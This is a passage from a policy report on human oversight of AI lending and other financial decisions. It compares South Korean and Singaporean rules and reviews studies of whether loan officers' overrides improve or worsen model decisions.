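### South Korea: supervision in the statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it imposes extra requirements on a class of sensitive uses, which it calls high-impact AI. These include judgments or evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and duties, such as loan screening and hiring.

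In South Korea, businesses responsible for a high-impact system must plan how they will manage its risks and protect users. As far as is technically feasible, they must be able to explain its results and the main criteria behind them. They must also provide for human management and supervision, and keep documents showing that they have done all this. The supervision requirement is legally binding but even less detailed than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, and it doesn't list the abilities overseers must have. A bank could have its officers approve each decision, or have them monitor the system and intervene when needed. Officials promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so the duty has had little force so far.

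Human involvement may also affect whether the duties apply. The science ministry, which administers the Act, has indicated that a system may be less likely to count as high-impact if a person takes part in the final decision. A lender might then appoint an officer to confirm each score and argue that its model is not high-impact. The European Commission rejects this argument for credit scoring, but the American OCC's tiers could allow it.

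Korean borrowers have stronger protection in two older laws. Since 2020 the Credit Information Act has let individuals ask whether a lender or credit bureau evaluated them automatically, learn the main criteria, submit information in their favour and ask for a new calculation. Since March 2024 the Personal Information Protection Act has given people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions and, in some cases, a right to refuse them. The right to refuse does not cover decisions necessary for a contract the person has asked for, which will often include loan decisions. In Seoul the plasterer could send in a doctor's note about her broken wrist and have the lender recalculate her score, but the Credit Information Act does not require a person to do the recalculation.

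Since 2021, the Financial Services Commission, which regulates the financial sector, has asked firms through its own AI guidelines to assign responsibility for AI and to apply stronger internal controls to services that could seriously affect customers' interests. In later drafts, the Commission added a principle that AI should assist human decisions and that staff remain responsible for them. This principle favours human decision-making more than the statute does, but it does not require an officer to sign each refusal.

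### Singapore: rating the system first

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and the supervisor of its whole financial sector, published its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and all forms of AI. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS considers a firm's observance of them when it assesses the firm's risk. The guidelines therefore carry more weight than US agencies give their own model guidance.

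A firm first sorts its uses of AI by the damage they could do. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to materially harm the firm, its customers or other stakeholders. Proofreading emails and summarising internal meeting notes are in this group, and might need only a ban on entering client information. All other uses go into an inventory that records details including the approved use, the training data and the people accountable.

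The firm then rates each use on three dimensions, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) named in its consultation draft and Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* explains. Impact is how a system failure would affect the firm, its customers and others. Complexity depends on the technology, its application and the data. Reliance covers how much autonomy the system has and how much people oversee the process it supports. The final guidelines keep the consequences of failure and the degree of autonomy as factors, according to The Straits Times.

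How a firm combines the three ratings can matter as much as the ratings themselves. Suppose the invented bank scores impact, complexity and reliance from 1 to 3. Its traditional scorecard and its language-model agent both refuse loans, so each scores 3 for impact. The scorecard scores 1 for complexity and the agent scores 3. Reliance is 3 if the system acts alone and 1 if an officer approves each decision.

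| System | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Sum | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard, acting alone | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Scorecard, officer approves | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Agent, acting alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Agent, officer approves | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

An officer lowers the rating of either system by two points if the bank adds the scores, but makes no difference if it takes the highest score, because a wrongful refusal does the same harm in every row. Adding the scores therefore rewards the bank for appointing even reviewers who do nothing useful, while taking the highest gives it no credit for good ones.

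A bank could also count its officers twice, because human oversight is both a factor in the reliance rating and one of the controls that a high rating calls for. It might cite its officers to bring the rating down from 9 to 7, and then cite them again as the control that a rating of 7 requires. The draft partly addressed this problem. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* explains that firms would assess both inherent risk (before controls) and residual risk (after controls). If the bank leaves the officers out of the inherent risk figure, it can count them once, in the residual risk figure. In any case, a bank would find it difficult to defend a low rating for a lending model, because MAS expects closer scrutiny and stronger controls for credit decisions and insurance underwriting.

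### What oversight has to achieve in Singapore

MAS's draft described the conditions for effective oversight but did not prescribe any of the FSB's forms of it. According to Hogan Lovells, firms would have to maintain suitable controls over each AI use throughout its life, review them regularly, give the people who monitor the system the ability and authority they need, and design the system so that those people can monitor it. This resembles Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act, except that a Singaporean firm would decide how much oversight each use needs.

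The draft went further than the EU's Act on human reviewers. It asked firms to allow for decision fatigue as well as automation bias, and to document human interventions, Mondaq reports. Decision fatigue is the decline in people's judgment after many decisions in a row. A bank can look for it if it records overrides, but not if it keeps only signatures. Suppose an officer reads 24 refusals each morning and 24 each afternoon, in random order. Over 20 working days, the officer overrides 48 of the 480 morning files and 12 of the 480 afternoon files. Because the order is random, both sets should contain about as many mistakes, so the officer is probably missing some in the afternoon. The bank could shorten the afternoon queue or give each officer fewer files.

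Human oversight is one of several controls in the guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), along with data governance, testing, monitoring and managing system changes. A firm could argue that better testing justifies lighter review. MAS also expects controls against harmful bias, especially where AI may unfairly deny people financial services. The guidelines still mainly regulate process, because MAS judges the controls and the firm decides what refusal rate counts as unfair.

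The guidelines give refused customers no right to a human reviewer. MAS's voluntary 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency come closest, recommending that firms offer people a way to appeal against AI-driven decisions and ask for a review.

Under Singapore's MAS guidelines, a firm remains accountable for AI that someone else built or runs. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026) reports that the firm should obtain enough assurance from the supplier to judge whether the system suits its purpose, and add controls where that assurance falls short. If the remaining risk is more than the firm will accept, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). British firms rely heavily on their suppliers' word, which suggests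 these expectations could be demanding.

### How the final guidelines differ from the draft

The consultation ran from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. MAS reported strong support for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk, and ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms in Asia, wrote that it strongly supported the regulator's aims. Respondents asked, among other things, whether they could use their existing governance structures and when basic policies would be enough. MAS accommodated them on both points.

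MAS had proposed dedicated cross-functional oversight for firms with material AI risk. In the final version, a firm may use its existing structures if they provide adequate oversight and coordination, and need not create an AI committee just to meet the expectation. This should spare smaller firms from setting up a new committee, but it also makes it easier for a firm to assign AI to an existing committee that knows little about it and gives it little attention.

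The test for basic policies seems to have changed more. Under the draft, as Hogan Lovells describes it, the full framework applied where AI was an integrated part of a firm's business processes, and basic policies were otherwise enough. The final test is whether poor performance could do material harm. The two tests can lead to opposite results. An email assistant that all 2,000 employees use daily is well integrated but can do little damage. A loan officer who occasionally pastes an applicant's circumstances into a chatbot and asks for an opinion has not integrated AI into the firm's processes, yet could refuse the loan because of the reply. The final test handles both cases better.

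MAS also gave firms more time than the single 12-month transition it had proposed. It now expects them to meet Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines, on the board's responsibilities, the inventory and the risk ratings, from 7 October 2027. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6, on controls and on staff and technology. According to Lianhe Zaobao, this second phase includes human oversight, fairness, testing and responsibility for suppliers' AI.

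The order is logical, since a firm must make its ratings before it can scale its controls to them. But for a year, a bank could have a lending model with the highest rating while the guidelines' expectations on human oversight were not yet in effect. The EU's oversight duties for credit scoring are due ten months earlier.

Firms already have guidance on good practice ahead of the deadlines. In March 2026 MAS published a toolkit that a consortium of 24 organisations, including banks and insurers, had helped to develop. Its main part is a handbook of 17 "considerations", each supported by practices that a firm can adapt. Hogan Lovells expects MAS to look at AI governance in routine inspections, and examiners will probably consult the handbook to judge what a reasonable firm does. If they do, industry will have written much of the standard that supervisors apply to it. This keeps the standard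 practicable, but firms have little reason to write down a practice that most of them don't want to follow.

The MAS guidelines already apply to AI agents, and MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what more guidance agents need. In July 2026, CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reported a proposal that could put agents in areas such as wealth management through more safety checks before they carry out a task. If those checks include a person's approval, Singapore will have added a prescriptive requirement to a regime that has so far avoided such requirements.

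| Regime | Legal force | Decisions covered | Who chooses the form of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, securities firms | Supervisory expectation (November 2024) | Investment recommendations, advice and research from language models | The regulator: a person checks facts before the client sees the output |
| Hong Kong, banks | Supervisory expectation (August 2024) | Generative AI in dealings with customers | The bank, with a human in the loop suggested at first |
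| Mainland China | Binding measures (July 2020) | Automatic approval of online loans | The regulator requires manual review, and the bank sets the triggers |
| Thailand | Supervisory expectation (September 2025) | Credit, account opening, deposits, withdrawals and transfers | The bank, probably, between participation and oversight |
| South Korea | Statute (in force January 2026) | High-impact AI, including loan screening | The firm, which must provide some human supervision |
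| Singapore | Supervisory expectation (from October 2027, human oversight by October 2028) | Any AI use that could do material harm | The firm, in proportion to its own risk rating |

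## Do human reviewers catch the errors of AI in financial decisions?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI system's errors but also create new ones by overturning correct decisions. Several lending studies have found a net gain from letting people adjust a model's answer. The gain came mostly from cases where the lender knew something about the borrower that the model did not, and it shrank when loan officers were tired, behind on their targets or lending to people from their home town. When researchers gave professionals a model biased against women, the professionals' choices became biased too. The effect of a mandatory review rule therefore depends heavily on who the reviewer is and how the bank treats them.

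### How good does a reviewer have to be?

Suppose a model makes 100,000 yes-or-no lending decisions and gets 4 percent of them wrong, giving 4,000 wrong decisions and 96,000 right ones. A reviewer then checks every case. She catches 30 percent of the errors, correcting 1,200 decisions, but she also overturns 2 percent of the right decisions, adding 1,920 new errors. The total number of errors rises from 4,000 to 4,720.

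The result looks odd because 30 percent sounds so much larger than 2 percent. But there are 24 correct decisions for every wrong one, so a small rate of mistaken overrides applies to a very large pile. To break even, the reviewer must correct as many decisions as she spoils, which means catching 1,920 of the 4,000 errors, or 48 percent. In general, if the model's error rate is *e* and the reviewer overturns a share *w* of the correct decisions, the break-even catch rate *c* is:

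*c* = *w* × (1 − *e*) / *e*

For yes-or-no decisions, this means that more than half of the reviewer's overrides have to be right. In the example, only 38 percent of her 3,120 overrides are right.

The reviewer is the same throughout the table, but what she reviews changes. The last row is for a bank that sends her only the 10,000 cases the model is least certain about, assuming that half of all the errors are among them.

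| Model's error rate | Cases reviewed | Errors before | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors after | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | All 100,000 | 8,000 | 2,400 | 1,840 | 7,440 | 23% |
| 4% | All 100,000 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 1,920 | 4,720 | 48% |
| 1% | All 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,980 | 2,680 | None |
| 4% | 10,000 least certain | 4,000 | 600 | 160 | 3,560 | 8% |

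Sending this reviewer only the uncertain cases makes her review beneficial overall, with a tenth of the work. As with any review by exception, though, nobody checks the remaining cases, which contain 2,000 errors. Review gets harder to justify as models improve. At a 1 percent error rate, reviewing every case would do more harm than good even if she caught every mistake, because she would correct 1,000 decisions and wrongly change 1,980.

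Counting all errors equally also hides who bears the losses. Suppose an officer reviews a batch of refusals and approves 144 of the applicants, of whom 90 repay and 54 default. She has made 36 more right decisions than wrong ones, but if a good loan earns the bank $600 and a bad one loses it $3,000, her approvals have cost the bank a net $108,000. A consumer regulator and the bank's finance director could reasonably disagree about whether she is a good reviewer.

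### Car loans with and without an underwriter

In 2013, one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States launched a system that could decide on loan applications without an underwriter. While the lender used both the system and its underwriters, it randomly assigned each application to one or the other. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compares about 140,000 of the resulting loans, which came from some 2 million applications through 4,000 dealerships. The journal version appeared in 2025, but the experiment tested an earlier generation of technology.

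Loans underwritten by the machine earned a profit of 29.1 percent, against 26.4 percent for loans underwritten by people. They were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, which was 6.8 percent lower than the human rate. But the machine charged interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher, so borrowers might view the extra profit less favorably.

Underwriters and the machine performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did worse on complicated loans, and especially badly near a limit set by the lender, which restricted loans above 125 percent of the car's value for high-risk borrowers. Underwriters competed with other lenders for each dealer's business, so they had a reason to approve risky loans just below that limit. Among loans just below it, those made by the machine had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years than those made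 by underwriters. The underwriters probably saw the risk but had an incentive to overlook it.

The experiment compared two ways of working separately. Nobody checked the machine's decisions, so it cannot show whether human review would have improved them. Another limitation is that its loans date from fairly calm economic times.

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines automated car lending at Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies before and after the pandemic began. The chance that a machine would decide an application jumped at certain credit scores. Borrowers just above and just below those scores were very similar, so Khoei could compare loans decided by machines with loans decided by people, using a sample of about 180,000 loans. Before the pandemic, the two groups had similar default rates. After it began, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within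 a year and 14.3 points more likely within three years.

The direction of the second estimate is more believable than its size. Only 2.7 percent of all loans in the sample defaulted within three years, and the estimate rests on the small group of borrowers, about 8 percent, who moved from human to automated decisions because of a threshold. A separate comparison between fully automated lenders and lenders that used both methods found an effect in the same direction.

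Khoei's explanation is that the models kept lending as if nothing had changed. The underwriters made smaller loans for shorter terms. They seem to have realised that government relief had temporarily inflated people's credit scores, and that workers in some industries were about to lose their jobs. The gap narrowed over the following years, presumably as lenders updated their models with post-pandemic data.

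Lenders that still had underwriters sent them only modestly more applications during the crisis, because the underwriters were already busy and hiring took time. A bank that plans to use underwriters when its model fails needs to employ enough of them beforehand.

### When people can change the model's answer

Supervisors usually want a person who sees the model's output and can depart from it. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later, a form of lending called trade credit. All the suppliers used Credit2B, a company whose neural network gave each customer a credit score and a recommended credit limit. In December 2018 the researchers gave half of the suppliers, chosen at random, a slider to raise or lower the limit based on their own knowledge. Nearly all the suppliers who received the slider used it.

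Over the next two months, late payment fell 13 percent further among the suppliers with the slider than among the others. The whole improvement came from private firms with no public accounts and no presence on social media. The slider did not help with listed companies or with private firms that were on social media, apparently because the model could find out most of what there was to know about them. The suppliers made large increases to a few limits and small cuts to many, so they seem to have used their knowledge mainly to spot customers whom the model undervalued.

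When several suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider made repayment worse, although future orders rose. The suppliers may have deliberately taken a risk to win business, which a model that only predicts late payment would not do. The test lasted only two months, and trade credit differs from a bank loan because it is tied to a sale of goods. One of the researchers also served on Credit2B's advisory board.

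*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) examines why some overrides work, using a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm's help. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, but too much disagreement made the decisions worse.

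The most useful overrides came when the algorithm's output was contradictory. Suppose a plasterer's file lists "irregular income" as the main reason for refusal, but another line shows that she never missed a payment during her leanest year. An officer who sees both has a specific reason to doubt the score. Lu said in an interview with ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons barely raised the number of overrides but made them more accurate. The evaluators wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. He added that the algorithm was already very accurate and that following it was usually sensible.

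*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies loan reviews at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to approve each loan, and its amount, interest rate and term. A loan officer then talks online with the applicant for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The company used fully automated lending from 2021 to mid-2023, then went back to loan officers, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates and it could no longer charge enough to cover the riskiest borrowers.

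The researchers examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the company had followed the AI, although the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43 percent of them. The AI had recommended refusing 61 percent of the 18,490 loans, so the officers were not simply following its recommendations.

On average the officers added 0.21 percent of the amount lent, but their contribution often varied by more than that depending on the circumstances. It was about 0.46 percentage points higher when an officer noted that the borrower's family would support the business, and about 1 point lower when the officer and borrower came from the same home town. Officers who trailed their colleagues in the number of loans approved contributed about 0.7 points less. Contributions also fell at the busiest hours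 and around national holidays, which the researchers take as signs of mental fatigue.

The average gain is the weakest of these findings, because nobody can observe what the AI's version of each loan would have earned. The researchers assumed that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms and that, when the AI refused a loan, the company would have lent the money to someone else at the usual rate. The comparisons between officers' circumstances depend less on these assumptions. The data do not include refused applications, since the company may not keep information about people it turns down. The study therefore cannot measure how many good applicants the officers wrongly refused, which is the error a consumer regulator cares about most.

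### Do reviewers correct a biased model?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a biased model from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023, about half from banking and half from human resources.

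The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier played a game for money. In the banking version, each received a small loan that tripled in value and chose how much of it to pay back. The researchers trained two models to predict who would repay well. The generic model used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The fair model was given neither. Each banker then chose between two applicants twelve times, either alone or with a recommendation from one of the models. The bankers' pay depended on how much a chosen applicant had paid back.

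Without AI advice, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model's advice, they no longer favoured women. With the generic model's advice, they favoured men and became more likely to pass over Italians. They followed the two models equally often, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

These professionals didn't follow their models very closely, although the common explanation for failures like this is automation bias, which EU law asks overseers to watch for. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. They overrode the models partly to suit their own preferences, with Germans tending to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians. The reviewers let much of the models'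 bias through and added some of their own.

Participants had a few euros at stake and chose between pairs on a screen, with no tax returns to read and nobody to call. A bank's officers have more to lose and more information, but they also answer to an employer. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A bank that wants its officers to challenge unfair refusals will probably have to tell them so explicitly.

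### The record beyond lending

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed signs of a gain.

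Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people had outperformed the AI to start with, but adding people to an AI that outperformed them worsened the results. This is a problem for mandatory review, because a bank usually adopts a model after finding it more accurate than its staff. The lending results fit this pattern, since the suppliers in the slider experiment improved on the model only for customers about whom it had little information.

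Most of the pooled experiments took place outside finance, and an average over 106 studies is weak evidence about any one review desk. The findings also may not apply to language models, because the lenders in the studies above worked with models that predict default or repayment. An officer who reviews a language model's work gets a fluent written argument for refusing the plasterer, and may have to reread her tax returns to learn whether the model read them correctly.

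### Green's objection, and what accuracy leaves out

Ben Green of the University of Michigan drew a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in public agencies, and argued that they fail in two ways. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Second, if everyone believes that a person is catching the errors, an agency can use a flawed algorithm that it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When something goes wrong, the employee who signed off is blamed.

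The argument applies fairly easily to banks. Suppose the invented bank knows that its model overstates the risk of self-employed applicants. It would have to retrain the model before launch if no officer reviewed the decisions. If an officer approves every refusal, the bank can instead tell its supervisor that a person takes responsibility for each one, and it might even claim a lower risk rating under the American OCC's tiers. If the officer catches 30 percent of the wrong refusals, the other 70 percent still go out, now with the officer's approval.

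An experiment at a large German savings bank suggests that a reviewer's signature can influence customers. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built a model that advised customers on investing in personal loans, and gave bankers the final say over its advice. The bankers changed the kind of advice that customers got, but its average quality stayed the same. The researchers then randomly gave customers either the model's own advice or the banker's final version. Customers followed the banker's version more closely, especially for risky investments.

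Customers responded just as strongly when the researchers presented the joint advice as the banker's alone, so they were not reasoning that banker and machine together must be more accurate. A further online experiment traced the effect to emotional trust in the adviser. Customers benefited in this case because the advice was sound. If the model had been poor, the banker's involvement would presumably have led them to follow its advice just as faithfully. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of a similar illusion of control inside organisations, where overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

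Defenders of human review answer that Green judges it by only one of its purposes. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, connects oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to correcting bias. A refused applicant may want an explanation, a chance to put her case to somebody, and a person who is answerable for the outcome. An experiment that counts defaults does not measure any of this. An officer who hears about a plasterer's broken wrist, explains the decision and still refuses her has not made the decision more accurate, but has treated her differently from someone who received an automatic email. The EU's data protection watchdog, EDPS (2025), points out that people may not know that a machine made a decision about them, which puts them in a weaker position against whoever runs it.

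That reply is persuasive for appeals but much weaker for a rule that an officer must sign every refusal, because the applicant never meets the officer and gets no explanation from the signature. Appeals also make it easier for a reviewer to correct more errors than she adds. Suppose 150 of the bank's 3,000 refused applicants appeal, and 60 of them were refused wrongly, since people with a good case are more likely to complain. A reviewer who overturns 2 percent of the correct refusals now has to catch only 3 percent of the wrong ones to break even. The reviewer also hears facts that the model never had. But appeals do not help the applicants who never file one, and these may well be the people with the least time or confidence.

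Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and then show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public gets a say. He was writing about government, but requiring evidence that oversight works would also suit banks. This requirement is compatible with the lending studies published after his article, because a bank whose officers improve on the model could show it. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the EU's law while it was still a proposal, similarly argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or increases it.

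### What makes reviewers better?

Time helps reviewers only if they spend it on the right cases. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check a language model's marking of 82 student test answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found it frustrating and ineffective. They thought it worked better to look for the model's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops recorded these impressions but did not measure how many errors each approach caught. The Chinese loan officers offer firmer evidence that workload matters, since they added less value at peak hours.

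The best-supported way to improve review is to give reviewers information that the model lacks. Such information explains the gains from the slider, and the Chinese officers did better when their notes recorded facts such as the prospects of the borrower's business or the reason for an odd cash flow. The same seems to hold in medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists did better when they had contextual information about the case, but on average did no better when they saw an AI's predictions. An officer who has only the model's data is poorly placed to correct it, so ten minutes on the phone with the plasterer would help more than ten more minutes with her file.

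Seeing the model's reasons can help, as it did in the experiment on self-contradiction, but not reliably. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people kept following poor recommendations even after the researchers explained how the algorithm worked and let them use it for several rounds. The article also mentions successes, such as child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice. The loan evaluators could compare the algorithm's reasons with a particular applicant's file, but a general explanation of how an algorithm works gives a reviewer nothing to check a case against.

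Reviewers need real permission to depart from the model, not just an override button. The suppliers with the slider had explicit permission, and nearly all of them used it. The German bankers had the final say, and their use of it did no harm. But reviewers can also misuse their authority, as the officers who lent too generously to people from their home town did. A bank could prevent this quite cheaply by passing such applications to somebody else. Pressure to meet a monthly target is harder to remove because the bank itself creates it.

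Another method is to plant known errors in the queue, though the main evidence for it comes from outside finance. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for target objects in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. The searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. People seem to search less carefully when they rarely find anything, and an officer who reviews a good model rarely finds an error. Airports project fake weapons onto screeners' monitors partly for this reason. Planted errors could plausibly make loan officers more attentive too, but that is an extrapolation.

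Planted files would also let the bank measure its officers. It could take old loans whose outcome it knows, strip out the dates and present them as refusals that the model recommends. If the borrower repaid, the officer should overturn the refusal, and if the borrower defaulted, the officer should confirm it. Suppose an officer sees 200 files of the first kind and overturns 60. Her catch rate is about 30 percent, give or take 6 points. Now suppose she also sees 1,000 of the second kind and wrongly overturns 20. That is 2 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 3 percent, and with a model that errs 4 percent of the time the break-even catch rate would then lie anywhere between about a quarter and 70 percent. The bank needs far more files to measure mistaken overrides than missed errors. (The test also flatters the officer a little, since the bank once approved all these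 borrowers and their files are probably easier to judge than real refusals.)

Tracking what happens after an override costs less, because the bank already has most of the data. The European professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to judge its officers on the quality of their loans, including defaults, as well as on how many they approved. After this change, the officers made better use of what they learned from borrowers. Home-town ties, weak monitoring and peer pressure did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the algorithm did more, perhaps because officers who expected blame for a default relied more on their own judgment when it was at its worst.

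Even a bank that carefully tracks an officer's decisions learns about only some of her mistakes. It finds out if she overturns a refusal and the borrower defaults, but not if she confirms a wrong refusal, because refused applicants have no repayment record. An officer who learns only from defaults, or whose bonus depends on them, will gradually become more cautious about helping people like the plasterer. Lu recommends that lenders regularly review how overrides affect both mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections. To find mistaken rejections, lenders would again need to make trial loans, this time to some applicants whom both the model and the officer would refuse.

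## When can a supervisor rely on results instead of prescribing checks?

A supervisor can rely on results when it can measure them cheaply, soon enough to prevent more harm, and for everyone the system affected. Fraud alerts come close to meeting these conditions. Consumer lending meets them for borrowers but not for rejected applicants, and investment advice barely meets them. Where results are hard to measure, a supervisor can prescribe a step if firms work in much the same way and their methods change slowly. Otherwise it has to make each firm plan and test its own controls. British supervisors found before 2008 that supervision based on results can easily turn into checking paperwork.

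### Who pays to work out what the law requires

A regulator that wants lenders to treat bereaved borrowers decently can specify in advance what that means, for instance a 60-day pause in payments after a spouse's death. Or it can require fair treatment and leave an ombudsman or a court to decide afterwards whether a lender was fair. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, would call the pause a rule and the duty of fairness a standard. In his analysis, they differ only in whether the law is given its content before or after people act.

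A rule costs more to write than a standard, because the regulator has to research the answer first, but it costs less to apply. Under a standard, each lender has to predict what an ombudsman will think, and the ombudsman has to work out the answer again in each dispute. The cheaper option therefore depends on how often the situation recurs. Suppose the research and consultation for a rule would cost £1 million, and each lender would spend £50,000 on advice under a standard. The two cost the same with 20 lenders. With 300 lenders the standard costs £15 million, and with three it costs £150,000.

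These calculations hold only if one rule suits every lender and stays right. A regulator that had to revise its rule on chatbots every year would either spend the million each time or enforce an outdated rule. On the other hand, Kaplow argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can cheaply learn what it requires. A small lender that cannot spare £50,000 for advice would probably guess what the law requires.

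Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards applies whether a supervisor prescribes steps or judges results. The UK's Consumer Duty is largely a standard about results. A 5 percent limit on loan defaults would be a rule about results because, unlike under the Duty, firms would know in advance which results are good enough.

### What the supervisor can see, and how alike the firms are

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules about how a firm plans (process rules), what it does (prescriptive rules) and what results it produces (outcome-based rules). They assume that firms usually know better than government how to reach a social goal, but have little reason to spend money on it or to share what they know.

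If government can measure results cheaply, they favour setting a target, because each firm will then look for the cheapest way to meet it. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, government can afford to find one good method and require everyone to use it. The case for process rules is strongest when results are hard to measure and firms differ. Their example is food safety. American inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry processors to find the points in production where they could control contamination, set their own limit for each, monitor it and keep records.

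Lenders use very different AI systems. One may have a ten-line scorecard, another a rented neural network and a third a language-model agent, and any of them may change its system within the year. A rule that an officer must approve each refusal requires the same step of all three, although human review helps in some settings and does harm in others. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, mandatory approval is a poor default for AI.

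Their reasoning is mainly about the costs of each type of rule, but a supervisor also has to consider whether the harm could be undone after it is measured. A bank can refund an overcharged customer, but it can't easily give back a house it repossessed because of a faulty score. If the harm is irreversible, a check beforehand may be worth having even when it is expensive and imperfect.

Process rules also have a weakness, because a firm can plan well and then do nothing. A Massachusetts law requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less. It does not require them to follow their plans, which the public cannot see. A bank could similarly run and document a bias test, find a disparity and leave the model unchanged.

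A results-based regime also depends on the relationship between supervisor and firm. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, Julia Black (2008) concluded that regulation based on broad aims, such as treating customers fairly, needs clear goals, predictable enforcement, firms that want to do more than the minimum, and trust on both sides. Without predictable enforcement, firms act cautiously, as some British risk departments seem to be doing with AI.

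Punishing firms for every small breach would not solve this. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, argues that firms would respond by demanding precise boundaries, turning the principles back into detailed rules. She also cites the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, who thought that negotiating over aims suits well-informed, well-intentioned firms. For firms that neither know nor care what they ought to do, he preferred a plain rule that an inspector can point to.

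A supervisor could require an officer's approval for each refusal until a bank has reliable figures on its wrongful refusals, and then let the bank choose its own method. This would give banks a reason to collect the figures, since those that did not would still need approval for each refusal. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has similarly suggested human review in the early stages of a chatbot's use.

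### Late defaults, missing refusals and rare disasters

A bank that judges its loans after one year will learn in December 2027 how this month's loans turned out, and by then it may have retrained the model twice or replaced it. Even a year can be too short. In the study of automated car lending during the pandemic, the extra defaults on machine-approved loans were about four times as large after three years as after one.

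A lender's own decisions determine whose outcomes it can record, so it has no repayment evidence on the applicants it refuses. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The hypothetical bank approves 7,000 people a month and refuses 3,000. If 210 of the borrowers default, the bank knows that its default rate is 3 percent, but anywhere from none to all of the 3,000 refused applicants would have repaid.

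The bank can try to fill the gap by assuming that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved ones with similar files, but this can badly mislead it. Perhaps its officers used to approve self-employed people who brought a letter from a regular client, and nobody entered the letters in the database. Those borrowers repaid well, so a model trained on the records will rate irregular incomes as safe, even for applicants who have no such client. The opposite error, rating safe applicants as risky, is harder to find because a bank that has always refused people with short credit histories has no record of how they repay its loans.

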